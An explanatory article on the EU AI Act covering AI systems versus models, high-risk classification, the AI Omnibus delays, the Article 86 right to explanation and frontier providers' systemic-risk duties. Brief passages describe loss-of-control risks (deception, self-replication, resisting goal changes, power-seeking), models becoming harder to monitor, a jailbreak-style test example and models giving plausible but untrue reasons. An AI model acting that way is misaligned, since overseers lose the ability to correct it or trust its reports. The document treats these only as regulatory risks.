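# Individual rights and systemic-risk duties for frontier AI under the EU AI Act

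## How the EU AI Act separates AI systems from AI models

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and begins to apply in stages that run to 2028, or to 2030 for some older public-sector systems. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission argues that existing legislation does not deal well enough with some of the risks of AI. Its example is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. The Act also has a separate set of rules for the risks that the most powerful AI could pose to society as a whole.

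An AI system is a product or tool that people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and an AI model is the trained component inside it. The Act regulates systems mainly by what people use them for, and general-purpose models by what they can do.

### Who is who

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other products. Under Recital 97 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is an essential part of a system but does not become one until somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

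Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm connects the model to a database of CVs, adds an interface and scoring instructions, and sells the result as a recruitment tool. A supermarket chain uses the tool to draw up shortlists and rejects an applicant. The laboratory is the provider of the model. The software firm is the provider of the system, because it develops the tool and markets it under its own name. The supermarket is the deployer, an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. Private use doesn't count, so the applicant is not a deployer if she uses a chatbot to improve her CV. She is the affected person, a term that is not among the 68 defined in Article 3.

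These labels determine who owes what to whom. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the supermarket, but not from the laboratory. Article 14 requires human oversight of the recruitment tool. If the laboratory's model is powerful enough, Article 55 requires the laboratory to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but gives the applicant no role in that process.

A company can hold several roles, as a developer does when it sells both a model and a chatbot that runs on it. But companies rarely become model providers by accident. Under European Commission guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Our software firm could fine-tune the laboratory's model on a few thousand CVs and stay far below that threshold.

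The line between model and system is less clear than the example makes it look. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, standards and legislation and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, and 43 of an AI model. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not a model. Sun, Parker and colleagues propose treating the trained parameters and architecture as the model, and calling it a system once it has other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

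The distinction between AI systems and AI models has practical consequences. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, which changed the system, but the disputed data may well have remained in the model. The European Commission considers that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as systems, so both sets of rules apply to them.

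### How a system becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's requirements for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. First, it can be a product such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. Second, it can be used in one of the areas in Annex III of the Act, which the law firm White & Case lists in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*: education and jobs, policing and the courts, migration, biometrics, critical infrastructure, and essential services, whether private (such as credit) or public (such as benefits).

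The same technology can be high-risk in one use and not in another. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives an example from the Commission's draft, in which a program that grades university students is high-risk but a similar program in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification is not. A recruitment tool remains high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. However, a provider can avoid that classification if the tool only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as organising CV information so that a recruiter can search it, or only checks work that a person has already finished.

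Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as shown by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A provider could therefore try to avoid the high-risk rules by selling a general-purpose assistant without mentioning hiring or lending. The draft prevents this, at least on paper, because it allows authorities to treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose unless the provider clearly excludes them. A broad disclaimer in the contract is not enough to exclude them.

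### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, mostly to provide documentation and respect copyright.

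The Act places heavier duties on models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists the criteria. The main one is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because these are hard to establish directly, the Act presumes that a model has them when its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for counting as general-purpose.

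The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page explains that developers allocate computing resources well in advance, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it. Computation is attractive as a test largely because developers budget for hardware before there is a model whose capabilities anyone could examine.

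A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model, despite the computation used to train it, does not match the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it notifies the provider. Otherwise, they apply from the day the model met the threshold, so objecting does not delay them.

Computation is only a proxy for systemic risk, and relying on it can also miss models that pose such risk. The European Commission accepted in its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks because of their reach or because of scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The criteria,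 which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page reproduces, include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data.

Which models count as "most advanced" changes whenever somebody releases a better one, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. The Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. As training runs grow, the presumption should cover more and more models that are some way behind the frontier, and their providers will have to argue that it should not apply.

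### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The model duties were originally due to start a year before the other set of rules, but the gap is now much wider. In July 2026 legislators amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply. The main dates are now as follows.

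| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first banned practices, AI literacy of staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general; the Commission's power to enforce the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
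| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The Commission could not enforce the model duties during their first year. Just before this changed, Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from August 2026.

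ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the amended dates. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the human oversight requirement. The right to an explanation is in a later chapter and still applies from 2 August 2026. However, it covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the rules that classify systems this way do not apply until December 2027.

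According to the recitals of the AI Omnibus, the delay was needed because the technical standards and guidance that companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting on time would therefore have raised costs without justification, according to the recitals. This account is broadly accurate. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint supervisory authorities, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that several still had not done so a year later.

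The Commission was also late with the voluntary Code of Practice for model providers. It published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline but three weeks before the providers' duties began. Providers of high-risk systems had nothing comparable, which is probably much of why the duties for models began on schedule while theirs were postponed.

The recitals also describe the changes as easing compliance without lowering protection. That is hard to accept for someone rejected by a ranking tool in early 2027, because under the original schedule the requirements would already have applied to the tool. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

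### "Superhuman", and three ways a rule may have to scale

Both sets of rules rely on people to judge what AI does, which raises the question of what happens when the AI is better at the job than they are. Here, a system is "superhuman" at a task if it outperforms the people who must judge its work on that task. A chess engine, for example, is superhuman at choosing moves, since no grandmaster can reliably correct it, but it cannot read a tenancy agreement.

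Whether a model counts as superhuman also depends on who is judging it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which European AI safety groups argue that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, have acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. A leading security researcher may be able to check an attack that such a model devises, but a hospital's IT manager or a generalist official mostly cannot, so the model is already superhuman relative to them. For some tasks, such as ranking job applicants, it is hard to tell whether a model outperforms people. Nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, so there is no clear score for comparing a ranking tool with a recruiter.

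A governance tool may therefore have to scale with capability, among other things, so that it still works when the system is more capable than its overseer. A loan officer who can override a credit model is a safeguard only if she can tell its bad outputs from its good ones. Regulators face this problem too. Uuk notes that by November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

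Volume is a separate problem for safeguards that work case by case. If an employer receives 50,000 applications and a recruiter needs three minutes to review the tool's assessment of each, reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours, roughly a year and a half of one person's working time. The software produces the ranking overnight. Even a recruiter with excellent judgment would have to review only some of the applications or review them superficially.

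Some harms involve no single decision or no identifiable victim. Recital 110 of the Act includes lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons and disinformation at scale among its examples of systemic risk. Neither involves a decision about a particular person that she could ask someone to explain. The recital also mentions discrimination at scale, which can consist entirely of individual decisions and still leave its victims unidentifiable. Suppose a tool shortlists 9% of applicants from one group when a fair process would have shortlisted 10%. Of 20,000 such applicants, 18,200 are rejected, including 200 who should have been shortlisted, but nobody can tell which 200. Each rejected applicant could get an accurate explanation of her own case without learning that anything was wrong.

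These problems can occur separately. A bank clerk could recompute a simple points-based credit score by hand, but people could not realistically review every result once the bank scores two million customers. A single conversation with a model may be enough to help someone design a pathogen.

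## What a person affected by an AI decision can demand

Most of the AI Act imposes duties on companies and leaves public authorities to check compliance. Article 86, however, lets a job applicant herself ask the supermarket that rejected her what part its AI ranking tool played in the decision and what the main elements of that decision were.

The Commission's original proposal did not include a right to explanation. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to limit wrong or biased decisions, and trusted existing legal remedies to deal with the rest. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that legislators added the right late in the drafting, with little discussion of what it would involve. Several of its terms are still unsettled.

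### Who can use Article 86

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation applies only if a deployer has taken a decision about the person. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, argues that the right applies whether or not a human took part. It covers decisions by a recruiter who consults a ranking as well as rejections that a system sends out by itself. The wording supports her, since asking about the AI system's "role" would make little sense if the right existed only where the system had decided everything.

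The decision must also be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, although it is on that list. This exclusion has little effect, because software that balances a power grid is seldom used to make decisions about a particular person. The omission of regulated products matters more. A diagnostic device can be high-risk because product law requires an outside assessment, but such devices are not listed in Annex III, so a patient whose treatment depended on one has no claim under Article 86.

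The right also doesn't cover a tool that is exempt from the high-risk class because it only does narrow or preparatory work. AlgoSoc warns that companies may stretch these exemptions, and a company that does so also removes the affected person's right to an explanation. The job applicant is less at risk because, as Nizioł notes, an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants almost certainly profiles them, though one that sorts CVs into folders by job title probably doesn't.

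The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Nizioł explains that a decision has a legal effect when it creates, changes or ends a legal relationship, as a dismissal does. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. Rejecting a job applicant doesn't end a contract, but the recitals of the data protection law give online recruiting without human intervention as an example of a significant effect, so a rejection should qualify.

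Finally, the person must consider that the effect harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc treats this condition as a filter that spares deployers from explaining systems with insignificant impact. Nizioł reads it as a subjective test, which the affected person applies herself, and concludes that the right reaches almost every decision made with a high-risk system. The text supports Nizioł's reading, because it refers to an impact that "they consider" adverse. The person therefore doesn't have to prove discrimination before asking for the information that might reveal it.

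Nizioł also thinks companies can use the right, because the text refers to "any affected person". Even if she is correct, this should rarely matter, since most uses in Annex III concern decisions about human beings.

### What the deployer has to explain

The deployer must give anyone who meets the conditions "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the AI system played and of the decision's main elements. A bank, for instance, would have to say whether its credit model determined the outcome, recommended it or only flagged the application for a closer look. It would also have to give the main elements of its decision, such as a short employment history and two missed payments.

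Article 86 gives an affected person the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the deployer's decision. The wording doesn't oblige the deployer to explain the model's internal computation or to hand over its code, parameters or training data. Article 86 also doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision or human review, and it sets no deadline for the reply. EU or national law can restrict the right further, as long as the national rules comply with EU law.

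The level of detail a "meaningful" explanation requires is unsettled. According to the recitals, explanations are meant to give people a basis for exercising their rights, so a statement that "AI supported our assessment" is plainly not enough. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* uses the case of credit scoring to argue that the usual technical methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that courts and companies should interpret "explanation" broadly. It connects this argument to the idea of "justifiable AI".

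*The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) uses a credit application to show why it matters how broadly Article 86 is read. AI models work with correlations, and researchers have found that owning a dog correlates negatively with creditworthiness. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that her dog lowered her score. She would then know what counted against her, but not why it should count or whether the bank was allowed to use it. That explanation would be enough on a narrow reading of Article 86, while a broad reading would also require the bank to give reasons that someone could defend or attack. The purpose stated in the recitals favours the broad reading, though the phrase "main elements" is a weak basis for a duty to justify.

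### The older right in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers some of these decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

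Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it doesn't, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, which is not binding. They read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general, not why it reached a particular result. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. Dirutigliano and Baldini still take the sceptical position, describing the GDPR provisions in a footnote as mainly rights to information.

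The EU Court of Justice has since decided most of this in favour of an explanation. The first relevant ruling, SCHUFA (C-634/21) of December 2023, concerned what counts as an automated decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. As AlgoSoc explains, this brought some partly automated decisions within the scope of Article 22.

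Without that ruling, a company could have avoided Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produced. The ruling also means the duty to explain can fall on whoever generates the score, whereas Article 86 always places it on the deployer.

The second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) of February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal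 data would have changed the result.

A company can't simply refuse on the grounds of trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person gets to see.

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. A person who can get an explanation under the GDPR therefore has to use the GDPR, and Article 86 fills the gaps. AlgoSoc expects the main gap to be decisions in which people and software both play a real part. Its example is a public body that uses an algorithm to flag possible benefit fraud and then has officials investigate each case. A second gap is decisions that use no personal data, such as shift allocations that an optimisation tool makes from aggregate figures.

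Other EU laws narrow the remaining gap in particular fields. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment. Dirutigliano and Baldini point to the Platform Work Directive, which gives people who work through apps a right to human review that includes an explanation. Article 86 probably matters most for jobseekers, students and benefit claimants, who have no such law.

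The GDPR provisions may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it lists when fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could then treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The proposal would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Employers might try to use this to refuse a request from a rejected applicant seeking evidence of discrimination. These amendments were not part of the AI Omnibus. The consultancy usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes them as still in the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. The current text and both rulings stand until then.

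The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, are also preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year.

### What human oversight and deployer duties add

An explanation comes after the decision. Human oversight is supposed to catch mistakes while the system is in use, and Article 14 makes this partly a matter of design. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do five things. For the supermarket's recruiter, they would mean roughly the following:

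- (a) understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, such as a sudden drop in scores for everyone from one college;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 70 is a probability or only a position in a ranking;
- (d) decide not to use the tool in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
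- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and people who have them may not use them. Point (b) calls for awareness of automation bias, and awareness is easier to document than resistance. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to examine each case. Its one fixed rule about individual results covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

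Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces as amended, sets out the deployer's oversight duties. The supermarket must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. But it can organise its own resources as it chooses, and the article sets no minimum time per application. An employer could probably formally comply by having one well-trained recruiter oversee thousands of applications, unless the tool's instructions for use required more.

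Several other duties in Article 26 help the applicant indirectly. The supermarket must follow the instructions for use and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

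The most useful duty for an affected person is in Article 26(11), which requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Without that notice, they might never know that AI was involved. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them. Article 86 sets no time limit for requesting an explanation, so someone who asks in the eighth month could still be entitled to one after the records needed to give a good explanation have been deleted.

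Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms could follow. They must also describe how human oversight will work and what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. They then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems.

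Ordinary private employers are not on this list, so the supermarket does not have to carry out such an assessment for its recruitment tool. It may well need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, however. Article 27 also does not entitle affected people to see the assessments it requires.

### Whether the explanation right already applies

According to ai-act-law.eu, the right has applied since August 2026, but the Chapter III rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

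One reading is that people can already use the right. Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can consult that list without waiting for the classification rule. The legislators also exempted a single paragraph of Article 6 from the delay and set a separate date for Articles 102 to 110, so they could have postponed Article 86 explicitly if they had wanted to. Their main reason for the delay, the lack of technical standards, has little bearing on whether an employer can tell an applicant why it rejected her.

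On the other reading, the right exists but applies to no system until December 2027, because none is legally high-risk before then. The exemptions for narrow and preparatory tools support this reading, because they are postponed along with the classification rule. If being on the list were enough, Article 86 would cover more systems in 2026 than in 2028, which can hardly have been intended. Deployers would also have to explain tools before providers had to supply instructions for them.

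The transitional rule in Article 111 is another obstacle to using this right today. In the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page, the Regulation applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and "this Regulation" includes Article 86, so the rule seems to exempt every hiring tool now in use, even if Article 86 is already in effect. The European Commission's *Recital 177* still refers to the general date of application, which gives a claimant some room to argue about tools first sold after August 2026, but a recital can't override the amended article.

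The same rule could limit the right well after 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the rule also exempts later copies of an older design, so a supermarket that buys a licence in 2029 for a tool first sold in 2027 could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86.

Official sources do little to settle the matter. The Commission's page for Article 86 shows the text as of 27 July 2026 but gives no application date. A timeline from the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, dates most of the Act's rules to August 2026 and the rules for Annex III systems to December 2027, which fits both readings. No court appears to have ruled on the question. The second reading seems stronger, mainly because of Article 111, so a person rejected in early 2027 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. The GDPR is the safer basis for her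 request.

### A rejected applicant asks why

Suppose the supermarket advertises a job as a trainee manager in March 2028 and receives 600 applications. Its recruitment tool, first sold that January, runs on a laboratory's frontier model. The tool scores each application out of 100 against criteria the supermarket chose. A recruiter reads the 40 highest-ranked applications and invites ten people to interview. The supermarket rejects one applicant who scored 58 and ranked 212th. It has told her it used a high-risk AI system, so she asks for an explanation.

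Her case meets all the conditions. The supermarket made the decision, the tool falls under employment in Annex III, a job rejection is significant, and she believes the tool marked her down for the years she spent caring for her mother.

To explain the tool's role adequately, the supermarket would have to tell her that the tool scored all 600 applications and that nobody read those ranked below 40th, including hers. The main elements of the decision might be that the job required two years of supervising staff, that the tool credited her with eight months, and that it gave no credit for the years without paid work. She could then dispute the eight months if the tool had misread her CV, and take advice on whether ignoring time spent on care unlawfully disadvantages women. A letter saying that the supermarket had many strong candidates and that AI assisted its recruiters would explain neither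 the tool's role nor the main elements of the decision.

Because no human read her application, the ranking effectively decided her case. She therefore has a good argument under SCHUFA that this was an automated decision, in which case the GDPR would entitle her to an explanation and normally to have a person look at her application. Article 86 would then cover only what the GDPR does not. If the recruiter had read all 600 applications and used the score as one factor among several, her GDPR claim would be weak and she would rely mainly on Article 86. An employer that stresses how carefully its staff review each case thus weakens her GDPR claim but strengthens her claim under Article 86. The applicant can't know beforehand how her application was reviewed, so her request should cite both laws.

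The supermarket depends on the software firm for the information it needs to answer her. Article 13 requires the firm to provide instructions for use. Under Recital 72, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), these should cover the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations and help deployers make informed decisions. But general instructions won't explain why one person scored 58, so the supermarket also needs a feature that reports what affected each score.

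*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers pass on such information in a standard document, which would describe the explanations of individual outputs and their limitations. A deployer could base its Article 86 answer on this document. The supermarket could also ask the model why it gave the score, but the model may give a plausible reason that isn't the true one.

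The laboratory, one step further away, has no duty towards the applicant. Article 25(4) requires it to agree in writing with the software firm on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to meet its obligations under the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agreement covers what the firm must do as a provider, but the duty to explain falls on the supermarket. The applicant therefore learns what the laboratory knows about how its model treats gaps in a CV only if the firm needs that information for its own compliance, or bargains for it, and then passes it on.

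The supermarket can also become the provider in several situations under Article 25. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems affect the last case in this table.

| What the supermarket does | Who is the provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Uses the recruitment tool as sold | The software firm |
| Puts its own name or trademark on the tool | The supermarket |
| Substantially modifies the tool | The supermarket |
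| Ranks applicants with a general assistant whose seller clearly excluded hiring | The supermarket |
| Ranks applicants with a general assistant whose seller did not exclude hiring | Probably the seller |

A company that becomes the provider takes on the duties in Article 16. It must have a quality management system, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and register it where required. A supermarket that only puts its own brand on the tool can agree by contract that the software firm will handle these duties.

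An employer could get into this position without noticing. A manager who pastes 600 CVs into an office chatbot and asks for the best 40 has arguably changed the chatbot's intended purpose to one that is high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be especially hard to discern, so there will be disputes about when it has changed.

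The original provider must then normally cooperate by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Sellers of general assistants have a strong reason to say so. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that, under the draft guidelines, consistently excluding high-risk uses also keeps them out of the high-risk rules. The supermarket whose manager used the chatbot would then have to give the applicant an explanation and the authorities a full set of provider documents, with no right to the information it needs for either.

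## What the developer of a frontier model must do

The laboratory whose model runs inside the supermarket's recruitment tool owes the rejected applicant no explanation. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, however, the laboratory has to deal with the dangers the model poses to society at large, and it answers for them to the European Commission. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the provider must:

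- (a) evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and their sources, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities "without undue delay";
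- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Adversarial testing means trying to make the model misbehave, for example by presenting a request for help with a nerve agent as research for a novel. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page, providers should evaluate a model, especially before they first put it on the market, and they have the same duties whether they sell it on its own or inside a product.

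Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough, how much risk is too much, or how many days count as undue delay. The Code of Practice covers testing and delay in some detail, but it mostly leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) limits the risks the provider has to consider. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities that put a model in the systemic-risk class. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that build on the model and use the results.

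The words "specific to" exclude more risks than any other part of the definition of systemic risk. Unfairly rejecting women who apply for a job is not specific to frontier models, even if a frontier model does it, because an employer can do the same with a spreadsheet. The definition can still cover guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen, since weaker models can't do that.

Read strictly, the phrase covers only dangers that weaker models do not pose at all. This would rule out even some standard examples, since fairly weak models can already help someone write malware. Read more loosely, it also covers dangers that become much worse as models become more capable. The recitals mostly favour the looser reading. *Recital 110* on artificialintelligenceact.eu treats systemic risk as growing with both capability and reach, and its list of possible systemic risks includes the spread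 of illegal, false or discriminatory content, which requires no great capability. But in *Recital 111* on the European Commission's site, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which is closer to the strict reading.

The Code leaves it unclear whether discrimination in hiring counts as a systemic risk. It makes being specific to high-impact capabilities an essential characteristic of such a risk, and growth with capability only a contributing one. On a strict reading, a developer could set aside discrimination in hiring altogether, but on a looser one it would have to assess whether bias does more damage when thousands of employers rely on the same very capable model.

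The definition also leaves out dangerous models that are not general-purpose. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could plausibly make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They call this judgement subjective, and researchers disagree about how much such tools would help an attacker.

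ESM3, however, generates proteins rather than human language, so it does not meet the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. The criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk mention biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

### The framework and the timing of assessments

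*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* turned the four duties into ten commitments. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who wrote it, were among the independent experts the AI Office appointed to draft the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

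A provider that signs the Code first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. In it, the provider must explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it would need at each level of risk, who is responsible for what, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions. The provider must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has drafted a template that marks which parts of a framework come from the Code.

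The framework also sets trigger points for lighter tests during the model's life. For example, a provider might run automated tests each time training computation doubles or before it gives the model access to new tools. The Code requires at least one full assessment before the model goes on the market. After that, the provider must repeat the assessment when something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must also do so every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

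The fixed deadline for a full assessment depends on the model's release, so a laboratory could use a new model internally for months after only the lighter tests. If those tests raise concerns, the laboratory must examine the model more closely, and its commitment not to proceed with unacceptable risks also covers development and internal use.

### Two routes to a list of risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires the provider to identify systemic risks by two routes. One is an open inquiry that starts from the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider compiles a list of possible risks, drawing on examples such as major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power and risks to animal welfare. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. Sources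 can be capabilities such as long-term planning, tendencies such as discriminatory bias, or circumstances such as the number of users.

The other route is a fixed list in Appendix 1.4. Whatever the inquiry finds, the provider must treat these four as systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** come from enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to develop, obtain or use such weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the harm they could do.
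- **Loss of control** is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It may arise from misalignment with what people intend or value, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals, or power-seeking. It may also arise when a model creates or improves other AI on its own.
- **Cyber offence** covers risks from enabling sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Examples are automating the search for vulnerabilities and the writing of code to exploit them.
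- **Harmful manipulation** means enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or people who take high-stakes decisions. The Code is especially concerned with long conversations and with influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

Three of these definitions mostly concern what people could do with a model, while loss of control concerns what the model might do without anyone intending it. The definition of manipulation is narrower than the word may suggest. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely user dependent on it would rarely qualify, so the provider would have to consider that dependence in the open inquiry, under public mental health.

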